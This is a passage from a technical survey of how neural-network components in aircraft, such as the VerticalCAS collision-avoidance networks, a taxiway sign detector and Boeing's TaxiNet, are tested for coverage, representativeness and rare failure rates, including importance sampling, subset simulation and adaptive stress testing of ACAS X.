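In their April 2026 study, Stefani and colleagues set the strictest standard available, 100% coverage, which requires at least one test in every cell that remains after a justified reduction. They divided the five VerticalCAS variables into intervals, or bins, and then reduced two of the variables to a single bin.

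| Variable | Width of a bin | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 30 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | 200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| τ, time to closest approach | 1 second | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | one advisory | 9 | 1 |
| **Total cells** | | **55,296,000** | **192,000** |

Each altitude bin is slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320. The study argues that bins should be finer where a variable matters more to safety, but uses bins of equal size for simplicity.

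Two rules then remove cells. The first, the altitude bound described earlier, removes cells where a level intruder is too far above or below for the gap to close in time. This bound reaches the full 1,500 feet when τ is about 26 seconds. The second removes cells where the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the own aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

There are 6,000 combinations of altitude and time. If a cell counts as inside the bound when its midpoint is, the first rule removes 1,224 of them and leaves 4,776. The second rule leaves 16 of the 32 vertical-rate bins for each. That gives 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 cells, which matches the published total and is 60.2% below 192,000. Most of the reduction comes from the rule about diverging aircraft, which removes half the cells by itself.

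Stefani and colleagues compared these cells with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the reduction, the data covered 2,001 of 76,416 cells, or 2.62%. The percentage fell because the reduction removed about 69% of the covered cells but only about 60% of all cells.

The dataset had nearly two million rows, but it left the great majority of cells empty and averaged about 300 rows in each cell it reached. This low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations were not designed for coverage. The list of 74,415 empty cells is useful because a team can turn it into new scenarios.

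The coverage percentage also depends on the width of the bins. If every bin were twice as wide, the 192,000 cells would become 24,000, and the same data would cover between 3.4% and 27% of them. An authority that asks for a coverage figure therefore has to agree on the bin widths first.

### Did the reduction remove anything that matters?

Stefani and colleagues state that their reduction discards no combination relevant to safety. The altitude bound nearly justifies this claim. It is based on the fastest possible closure, so even a network that gave the worst possible advice could not cause a near mid-air collision from outside the bound. There is a small gap at the edge if cells are kept or discarded according to their midpoints, because a cell can then be discarded even though one corner is inside the bound. Slightly wider limits would fix that.

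The bound also assumes that the intruder flies level, but the study's ODD allows the intruder to climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet per minute. If both aircraft can change altitude, the vertical gap can close twice as fast. At a τ of 10 seconds, the limit rises from 633 to 1,167 feet, so an intruder 1,000 feet above becomes relevant. The study acknowledges that the formula must use the sum of the two rates in such encounters, but it does not include these encounters in its count of cells.

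The rule about diverging aircraft can also be wrong when the intruder is moving, because it uses only the own aircraft's vertical rate. Suppose the intruder is 600 feet above and descending at 2,500 feet per minute, while the own aircraft descends at 500. Under the rule, the encounter counts as diverging, but the gap is closing at 2,000 feet per minute and will be down to 100 feet in 15 seconds.

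The rule is unsafe even when the intruder flies level, because it assumes that the network will not make an encounter more dangerous. Suppose the own aircraft is 300 feet below a level intruder and descending at 500 feet per minute, with 20 seconds to closest approach. If it keeps descending at that rate, it will pass 467 feet below the intruder. Now suppose the network wrongly issues a climb advisory, and after five seconds the aircraft is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. It will then pass only 33 feet above the intruder. The advisory has turned a harmless encounter into a near mid-air collision, and the reduced set of cells contains no test that would reveal the error.

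A collision-avoidance system must not give advice when there is no danger, so testers should look for unnecessary advice in diverging encounters. They might reasonably test these cells less densely than the converging ones, but removing them altogether assumes the correct behaviour that the tests are supposed to check.

The study omits the previous advisory because it does not describe the positions of the aircraft, even though it determines which of the nine networks runs. Including it would increase the number of cells from 76,416 to 687,744. The existing data would then cover between 0.29% and 2.62% of them, depending on how many previous advisories occurred in each original cell.

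If a team kept all five variables and used only the altitude bound, with both aircraft free to climb or descend, it would remove about a tenth of the original 55,296,000 cells, leaving roughly 50 million. That is far too many for full simulations of each encounter, but the VerticalCAS networks are tiny, and a computer could probably calculate their advisories for 50 million single states in minutes. The reduction may therefore be unnecessary for checking individual VerticalCAS advisories, but it matters more for sequences of advisories and for systems with many more conditions. Stefani and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept and plan to try the method on a larger ODD.

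For larger systems, they propose grouping related conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and leaving out very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees. Both steps need the same scrutiny as the rule about diverging aircraft. A group can hide a difference that affects the model, so they recommend temporarily splitting groups to check for such differences.

Even tests that cover every cell do not show how the model behaves between the tested points. Under objective LM-12 in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, applicants also have to show that the trained model is stable throughout the ODD when its inputs fluctuate, for example because of sensor noise. One point per cell is not enough to show this, so a tester would need to try several slightly different points in each cell and pay particular attention to the edges and corners of the ODD.

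### Coverage inside the network

Two inputs can produce very different activity inside a network even if they come from neighbouring cells, or almost the same activity even if they come from distant ones. Stefani and colleagues accept this limit of their method and regard coverage of the network's internal states as a complement.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the first widely used measure of this kind. An artificial neuron outputs a number for each input. Testers set a threshold and count the neurons whose output exceeds it for at least one test. If a layer has four neurons, and one image activates the first and third while another activates the first and second, the two images together cover 75% of the layer. The measure is modeled on statement coverage, with neurons in place of lines of code.

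Neuron coverage is crude because a neuron counts as covered after a single strong response. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records the range of each neuron's output on the training data, divides that range into sections, and counts how many sections the tests reach. It also counts outputs outside the range. Other measures are based on combinations of neurons, or on how far the network's internal activity on a test is from any activity seen in training.

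If any of these is a good measure of test quality, test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They modified existing methods of generating adversarial images so that the images would also activate more neurons, and compared the resulting test sets. Test sets with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, contain less natural-looking images, and produce wrong answers concentrated in fewer classes.

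*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison with a larger model and sharper images. Tests generated to increase neuron coverage again uncovered fewer defects than tests generated by calculating which changes to an image would most increase the model's error. Weiss and Tonella (2022) studied how to choose which images from a large collection to examine first. Across 32,200 trained models, they confirmed that simple scores based on the model's uncertainty were better for this than neuron coverage.

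*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to a safety engineer's needs. The experiment used natural images and grouped similar mistakes, so that a hundred failures with one cause counted as one fault. The variety of the images in a test set, measured from their visual features, predicted the number of faults the set would reveal much better than the coverage measures did.

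These experiments mostly used image classifiers on public datasets, so a collision-avoidance network with a few numerical inputs might behave differently. The MLEAP team tried neuron coverage on its aviation tasks, but concluded that no method, including this one, was sufficient alone. A plausible reason for the poor results is that strange images produce strange activity inside the network, so a tester can raise coverage by making images that no aircraft camera would record. Sahu and Carlan's synthetic stop signs may have had this weakness.

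One response is to measure coverage in a space whose points correspond to realistic inputs. In *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, Dola, McDaniel and colleagues apply combinatorial testing to a latent space, a compact numerical description of images learned by a second model. They divide this space into ranges, choose combinations of ranges, and turn them back into images. The resulting tests should be varied or rare but still plausible. For the sign detector, this could produce unusual mixtures of lighting and background that nobody had listed. It would be unlikely to produce snow if the second model's training images contained none, so engineers would still have to check the generated images against the ODD.

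## Estimating failure rates from representative tests

A team can test every cell of an ODD and still not know how often the component will fail in service. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a program that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see 90.7% accuracy.

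Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for each animal by its share of the German population, or by choosing their photographs in those proportions. Either way, they would have needed to know the proportions, which statisticians call the target distribution.

### Where the target distribution comes from

Stefani and colleagues, in their August 2026 study of collision avoidance, rank the possible sources for a parameter's distribution. Engineers should use real operating data when available, then a reference simulation, then an assumption with a physical basis, then expert knowledge or an industry standard. If they have none of these, they should mark the parameter as undefined and investigate further. They should also record where each distribution came from and why they chose it.

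The paper's example relies on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions because operating data take a long time to collect. It assumes a normal distribution for the aircraft's vertical rate, since extreme rates are rare, and a uniform distribution for τ, the time to closest approach, since the simulator records the countdown at fixed intervals. The second assumption is more likely to hold than the first, but it describes rows in a data file. A fault tree needs a failure rate per encounter, which is different from a failure rate per row.

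For the sign detector, an airline's records would show when and where its aircraft taxied, and weather reports would show the visibility. Neither would show how often snow covers part of a sign, so the team would have to estimate that. If the team assumes one sign in 2,000 and the true rate is one in 500, snow will cause four times as many failures as the team predicted.

Even a rough statistical model of the operating conditions may still be worth having. Wiesbrock reports experiments in which such models gave significantly better results than choosing tests by combinations alone.

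### Comparing the test data with the target

The usual check is the chi-squared test, which EASA names among its suggested methods. Engineers divide a parameter's range into bins and compare the number of tests in each bin with the number they would expect:

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ), summed over all bins.

Here Oᵢ is the number of tests in bin i, pᵢ is the bin's share of the target distribution, and n is the total number of tests. With three bins, the statistic exceeds 5.99 for only 5% of random samples from the target distribution, so engineers commonly reject data with a higher value. The chi-squared test is reliable only if the expected number of tests in every bin is at least about five.

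Two other measures describe the size of the mismatch. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where qᵢ is the share of the test data in bin i. Stefani and colleagues define Cramér's V as √(χ²/n). Both are zero when the data match the target exactly.

The table compares two invented test sets for the sign detector with an invented target.

| | Target | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
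| Day | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Dusk | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Night | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| χ² with 1,000 encounters | | 2.07 | 114 |
| χ² with 100,000 encounters | | 207 | 11,429 |
| KL divergence | | 0.001 | 1.06 |
| Cramér's V | | 0.05 | 0.34 |

Set A is close to the target distribution, but with the same proportions it passes the chi-squared test at 1,000 encounters and fails badly at 100,000. The test checks whether the data could have come from exactly the target distribution. Hardly any real dataset comes from exactly its target distribution, and a large enough sample will reveal even a trivial difference. KL divergence and Cramér's V don't grow with sample size as the chi-squared statistic does.

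Set B has no night encounters, so the KL divergence formula would divide by the night bin's share of zero and give an infinite result. Stefani and colleagues avoid this by giving each empty bin a share of one in a million, which produces the 1.06 in the table. A share of one in a thousand would have produced 0.37, so they fix the value in advance and document it.

According to Stefani and colleagues, the EASA and Collins Aerospace project ForMuLA compared the durations of flight regimes, which are parts of a flight such as climb or cruise, with the normal distributions that the ODD prescribed. The team used the chi-squared test as its main example, alongside the Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson-Darling tests. Some data failed even though they looked like a good match on a plot. The team could change the result by changing the significance level, but would then have to justify the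 change. Small or empty bins and the limited amount of data also made the chi-squared test less reliable.

### The collision-avoidance results

Stefani and colleagues applied the three measures to 1.97 million rows from simulations of each of two systems, one giving vertical advice and the other horizontal. They first tried the chi-squared test on the vertical system's τ values, which were almost perfectly uniform by design. The values failed the test by many orders of magnitude however many bins were used, so the researchers dropped it. The sample was also less informative than its size suggests, because the test assumes independent observations and successive rows from one simulated flight are closely related.

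The study then rated every parameter on the other two measures, KL divergence and Cramér's V, using its own thresholds because EASA sets none. A KL divergence below 0.05 is excellent, below 0.15 is good, and 0.50 or more is a fail. The corresponding limits for Cramér's V are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. These limits are rules of thumb, and the study does not connect them to any effect on safety.

| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | KL divergence | Published V |
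|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | | |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
| Own vertical rate | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507, fail | 0.2357, moderate |
| τ | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| *Horizontal system* | | | | |
| Range to intruder | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236, excellent | 0.0212, excellent |
| Bearing | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate |
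| Relative heading | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |
| Intruder speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444, excellent | 0.0202, excellent |
| τ | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019, excellent | 0.0060, excellent |

Relative altitude shows why coverage and representativeness need separate checks. The data covered almost 90% of the bins, but most data points lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread over 5,600 feet. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the target may explain part of this mismatch, since real encounters also cluster at small altitude differences. They would replace it with a distribution from air traffic surveillance.

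The published V values look too low. By the formula above, a V of 0.168 would mean that the share of data in any altitude band differs from the target by at most 8.4 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with data so much more concentrated than the target. Elsewhere in the study, Stefani and colleagues describe V as also divided by the degrees of freedom (the number of bins minus one), and the published figures make much more sense if they come from that version. With 100 bins, undoing the extra division would raise the V for relative altitude to about 1.7. Relative altitude, own vertical rate and bearing would then fail, and range to intruder would drop from excellent to moderate.

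Even when engineers calculate them correctly, both measures can miss the gaps in a test set that matter most for safety. In the earlier example, one encounter in 2,000 combines dusk, a wet surface and snow on the sign, and the detector misses half of these signs. A test set that omits this combination but otherwise matches the target has a KL divergence of about 0.003 and a V of about 0.02. Both values count as excellent, yet the missing encounters cause more failures than the whole budget allows. Stefani and colleagues also require at least one sample in every bin, but they check one parameter at a time, so this would not reveal the missing combination.

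### How many tests a claim needs

Once the test data follow the target distribution, engineers can calculate how far the measured failure rate might be from the true one. Pai does this for single images using Hoeffding's inequality. For η independent images from the target distribution, it gives

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2ηε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the accepted risk of a larger error, and solving for η gives

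η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

The sign detector's network may miss the sign in at most 10% of test images, and its generalisation error may be at most 12.4%. Pai takes half the difference as a safety margin, so ε is 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. The test then needs ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 images, which rounds up to 26,393. Using the whole difference of 0.024 would require only about 6,600 images.

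Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, so it is pessimistic here. Pai suggests that a normal approximation could require fewer images. With a true miss rate near 0.1 and the same ε and δ, it gives about 6,800. Some researchers instead try to bound the generalisation error using properties of the network, but the final report of EASA's MLEAP project warns that some measures based on weight size correlate negatively with generalisation.

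The target for the whole component is 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per encounter, and a simpler calculation gives the number of encounters needed to support it. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a component that only just misses the target should have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998), or 14,978 encounters.

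With two signs per flight, that is about 7,500 flights. The team needs about 23,700 encounters to allow one failure and about 31,500 to allow two. Before testing begins, it has to choose how many failures to allow, because a team that extends the test each time the component fails will eventually pass some components that it should reject.

The failure-free test is also hard on good components. A detector that misses one sign in 10,000 is twice as good as it needs to be, but it has a 78% chance of missing at least one in 14,978. Wiesbrock gives a formula that takes account of this risk. If p₀ is the highest acceptable failure probability and p the one that the developers expect, then

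n ≥ (z₁₋α · √(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β · √(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p₀ − p)².

Here α is the risk of rejecting a component that performs as expected, β is the risk of accepting one that only just fails the requirement, and each z is the matching value from the normal distribution. With both risks at 5%, each z is 1.645, and the sign detector needs about 158,000 encounters. Developers can reduce this number by building a component much better than the target, which increases p₀ − p.

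These figures apply to an average over all encounters. Wiesbrock describes a system for detecting people on railway tracks that misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average meets a limit of one in 100 million, although the system fails that limit for dark-skinned people. To show that the system meets the limit for each group, testers need a full sample from each. The same applies if an authority wants the sign detector's rate shown separately for day and night.

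### Why twelve images of a sign are not twelve tests

The sample sizes above assume independent tests, but successive frames of one sign share lighting and dirt on the lens, so a network that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

In the worst case, all twelve images succeed or fail together. The chance of missing the sign altogether is then the same as the chance of missing it in one image, 0.1, which is 500 times the target. If misses were independent across images, the confirmation rule would have reduced that chance to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

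A much weaker dependence can also push the component's miss rate above the target. Suppose the network misses 80% of images of one sign in twenty and 6.3% of images of the rest. The overall miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the component now misses 4.9% of signs, about 245 times the target. Almost all of the missed signs are from the difficult group.

Pai uses the independence assumption only to set requirements, and wants engineers to verify the component on correlated images. Pai considers the assumption legitimate for setting requirements because random behaviour lies between perfect detection and consistent failure, and the resulting requirements meet the safety objective by construction.

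The verification evidence has to show that the component meets the requirement on whole encounters. Pai's list also includes the limit on single images, which a developer with millions of frames and only a few hundred signs will find much easier to meet.

Correlation also increases the number of frames needed for the 26,393-image calculation. If the team uses 12 frames of each sign, and the results for any two frames of the same sign have a correlation of 0.9, a standard formula from survey statistics multiplies the required number by 1 + 11 × 0.9, or 10.9. The team then needs about 288,000 frames, from about 24,000 signs. With one frame per sign, it would need 26,393 signs, only about 10% more.

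Encounters can be correlated too. An aircraft that passes the same ten signs 1,500 times each has 15,000 encounters, but a network that recognises only those ten signs will make no errors. Varying the weather does not solve this, because it adds no new signs.

### Rates too low to test

For a catastrophic failure condition, the objective is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the same calculation, demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 342 years, and any change to the software during that time would raise doubts about whether the hours already flown still counted.

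Computer scientists made this argument about conventional software long before engineers proposed neural networks for aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined ways around it. One was to predict reliability from the falling rate of failures as programmers removed faults, but at very low rates, the failures needed to fit such a model would take far too long to appear. Another was to have separate teams write versions of a program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Showing that they were independent enough would again require an impossible amount of testing.

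Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. If the observer starts with almost no information and sees t hours without a failure, there is about an even chance that the next t hours will also be failure-free. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100,000 is 9%. To believe in a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a test of realistic length, the observer must have been nearly convinced of it before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini judged that other evidence, such as good development practice and experience with similar products, was too weak to justify that much prior confidence.

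Both arguments apply to learned components, and relying on a disciplined development process is a weaker defence for them because developers expect a trained model to keep making mistakes. Testing can provide evidence that the sign detector meets its target of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but it is expensive. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, designers must make the surrounding system prevent the model's errors from causing an accident, even if those errors are much more frequent than the failure rate allowed for the function.

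A thousand computers, each running a simulation a thousand times faster than real time, could cover three billion hours in about four months. But the result would be valid only if the simulator reproduced the dangerous events that happen about once in a billion hours, and nobody has much data on those.

### Reaching rare failures with fewer simulations

When engineers trust a simulator, they can use it to estimate a rare failure rate without waiting for failures to occur at random. The more direct method is importance sampling, in which engineers run more tests where they expect failures, then give the results of those tests less weight to correct for the oversampling. The same correction would have given the cat and dog testers the right answer. If p(x) is the probability density of condition x in service and q(x) is its density in the tests, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x), each pass as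 0, and the estimate is the average over all tests.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tests a neural network that finds runways in images from the flight simulator X-Plane. The engineers vary conditions such as glide slope angle and distance, and the simulator draws each image, so they don't have to search through pixels. They assume glide slope angles have a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees.

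Suppose the detector misses the runway whenever the slope exceeds 5 degrees, which happens on 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ of approaches. To estimate that figure with a standard error of 10% by ordinary random sampling, engineers would need about 3.2 million simulations. If they instead centre the test slopes on 5 degrees and keep the same standard deviation, the detector fails in half of the tests. A failure at 5 degrees then counts as 0.00034 of a failure, and failures at steeper slopes count for less. This method gives the same precision with about 450 simulations.

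That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the detector also missed every runway at slopes below 1 degree, the true rate would be twice as high. Tests centred on 5 degrees would practically never include such a slope, so the estimate would be half the true rate, and its calculated error would still look small. Some early reliability methods had a similar weakness. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024) explains that they used a linear approximation and relied entirely on the most probable failure point.

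Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, needs less advance knowledge because it works towards the failures in stages. Engineers define a series of conditions, each harder to meet than the one before, that ends in failure. *Rare-Event Chance-Constrained Flight Control Optimization Using Surrogate-Based Subset Simulation* (2020) writes the failure probability as a product:

P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁).

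Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest number of simulations. For the runway detector, engineers might proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 approaches from the operating distribution and record the detector's confidence in each.
2. Keep the 100 approaches with the lowest confidence. The highest confidence among them becomes the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to these approaches, accepting or rejecting each change so that the results follow the operating distribution below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 approaches again.
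4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a good share of the approaches are actual failures.

*Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Stochastic Gradients* (2021) gives the estimate as (N_f/N) · p₀ᵏ, where p₀ is the share of approaches kept at each stage, k is the number of thresholds, and N_f is the number of failures among the last N approaches. If the detector's confidence falls steadily as the slope gets steeper, the thresholds will be at slopes of about 3.6, 4.2, 4.5 and 4.9 degrees. About 317 of the last 1,000 approaches will be steeper than 5 degrees, so the estimate is 0.317 × 0.1⁴, or 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. This takes fewer than 5,000 simulations, although the standard error will be 20% or more. With 5,000 ordinary random simulations, engineers would have an 85% chance of seeing no failures.

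Researchers at the Technical University of Munich have applied subset simulation to aviation. *Efficient verification and validation of performance-based safety requirements using subset simulation* (Mishra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2021) applies it to aircraft requirements that limit the probability of inadequate performance. *Integration of Vine Copula Dependence Structures into Subset Simulation* (Höhndorf, Wang and colleagues) addresses accident probabilities of 10⁻⁸ or lower. For a probability of 10⁻⁸, keeping a tenth of the samples at each stage would take eight stages. With 1,000 simulations per stage, the total would be about 8,000, while ordinary sampling would need about 100 million simulations to produce one failure on average.

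Höhndorf and colleagues focus on how the inputs depend on one another. A copula describes this dependence separately from the distribution of each input, and a vine copula combines copulas for pairs of inputs to describe the dependence among many. Dependence can greatly change how often dangerous conditions coincide. Suppose that one landing in a hundred has a strong tailwind and one in a hundred has a late touchdown. If the two are independent, they coincide on one landing in 10,000. If a tenth of the landings with a strong tailwind also have a late touchdown, they coincide on one in 1,000. A simulation that treated the inputs as independent would underestimate this rate by a factor of ten, however many stages it used.

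Subset simulation also needs a measure of how close each test came to failure. In a collision-avoidance simulation, the obvious measure is the distance between the aircraft. For a vision network, engineers might use the confidence score, but a network can be highly confident on one image and wrong on another that looks almost the same. If the score gives no sign of a nearby failure, the stages may lead away from it. Engineers sometimes save time by replacing an expensive simulator with a surrogate, a fast statistical model fitted to a limited number of runs. A surrogate that smooths over the gaps between runs can also miss isolated failures, because the surrounding runs give no sign of them.

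Importance sampling and subset simulation both assume that the distribution of inputs is known, and small errors in it have large effects on the estimated probability of rare events. If the standard deviation of the glide slope were 0.6 degrees instead of 0.5, slopes above 5 degrees would be more than 13 times as common. An engineer would need a great many recorded approaches to distinguish the two distributions at their extremes, because most landings are close to 3 degrees under either one.

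## Searching for conditions in which the component fails

Engineers who want to know how a component can fail, rather than how often, can ignore how frequently each condition is expected in operation and run all their tests where failures seem likely. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, which researchers call falsification, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Results from the first two tasks are easy to mistake for estimates of that probability. In the importance-sampling example above, the runway detector failed in half of the simulations, although its true failure rate was 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. For this reason, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* uses separate measures for the share of simulations that fail and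 the estimated probability of failure.

### The parts of a search

A search needs a simulator, a set of conditions it can adjust, a measure of how close each run came to failure, a method for choosing the next run, and a rule for stopping. It then runs as a loop:

```
repeat until the stopping rule applies
    choose conditions, using the results so far
    simulate the system under those conditions
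    record the conditions and the margin
    if the margin is negative, save the run as a failure
```

For the sign detector, the adjustable conditions might be the time of day, the cloud cover, the amount of snow on the sign and the taxi speed. At 30 knots, the crew needs about 66 metres to react and stop, so the margin could be the aircraft's distance from the sign when the alert sounds, minus 66 metres. An alert at 80 metres has a margin of 14 metres, and one at 70 metres has a margin of 4 metres. Both runs pass, but the next runs should use conditions similar to those in the second.

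*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists several methods for choosing the next run, including genetic algorithms, surrogate models, reinforcement learning and cross-entropy optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest score. Cross-entropy optimisation repeatedly shifts the sampling towards the conditions that gave the worst results. Falsification methods tend to find only one kind of failure, according to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023). A team that wants a varied set of difficult cases can exclude the conditions around each failure it finds and search again.

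### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

A powerful search can produce failures that nobody needs to worry about. In a simulated encounter between two aircraft, a search could always make one of them swerve into the other at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, avoid this by looking for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. They use reinforcement learning with this reward:

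- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of the disturbance x when the simulation is in state s.

The miss distance guides the search towards a failure. Once the search has found one, only the logarithms can improve the score. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest score. For example, a path that needs a single manoeuvre with a probability of one in a million has a logarithm of −13.8. A path that needs three manoeuvres, each with a probability of one in 50, scores higher because its logarithms add up to −11.7.

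Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X for the FAA. The prototypes were conventional software, but the method treats the system as a black box and would work the same way on a neural network. At each one-second step, the search chose the seed for the simulator's random number generator, which determined what the pilots did next. Because the software's internal state was hidden, the search could not save an encounter halfway through and resume it, but it could reproduce the encounter by replaying the same list of seeds.

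The search used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices. In each iteration, it follows seeds that have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new seed, completes the encounter at random and updates the scores along the path. The search stopped after 2,000 iterations for each encounter between two aircraft.

The starting positions came from a statistical model of radar data covering all United States airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. The search could vary how the pilots flew when they were not following an advisory, but it therefore could not find failures caused by a faulty sensor or a pilot who ignored an advisory.

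The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. One pilot received an advisory to climb, but by the time the pilot responded, their aircraft was below the other and climbed towards it. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations, the search found near mid-air collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

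Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found no near mid-air collisions. But the 18% includes every starting position where at least one of many variations ended in a near mid-air collision, so it is not a failure rate. In nearly six million simulated encounters from the same statistical model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision rate of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousandth of the 18%.

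Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS, the system it replaces, side by side and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. They kept up to ten paths from each position, so many were probably variations of one another. The difference is clearer when counted by starting position, since the ACAS X failures came from 10 positions and the TCAS failures from 22.

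### TaxiNet and its failures

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway or taxiway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's sideways offset from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into a steering command. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the network as having 24 layers. The system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* uses a network with the same two outputs.

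Tests of TaxiNet need to be closed-loop, because a wrong estimate moves the aircraft and so changes the next image. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, ran such tests in the flight simulator X-Plane, using a search toolkit called VerifAI. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The margin for a run is therefore

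ρ = 1.5 − (largest offset during the run, in metres).

ρ is 0.6 if the aircraft strays 0.9 metres from the centreline and −2.5 if it strays 4 metres. In many runs the aircraft started away from the centreline, so it had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay there until the run ended at 30 seconds.

The researchers varied the aircraft's sideways position, its distance along the runway, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. Runs started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off the runway heading, between 6 am and 6 pm. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%.

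Plotting the margin against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered the aircraft off the runway around 1,450 metres from the start, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted markings. On clear afternoons its results were erratic even though the images were bright, which was harder to explain. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator and repeated the runs, the erratic results disappeared.

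They also replaced the network's estimates with the true offset and heading in the failed runs. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, which showed that the fault was in the network and not the controller.

### Retraining on the failures

Fremont and colleagues next trained new versions of the network. The first three used the same number of training images as the original. For the last three rows of the table, they continued training the first retrained version with 20% more images.

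| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random conditions, plus 20% more of the same | 85% | not given |
| Random conditions, plus 20% from a search for failures | 82% | not given |
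| Random conditions, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not given |

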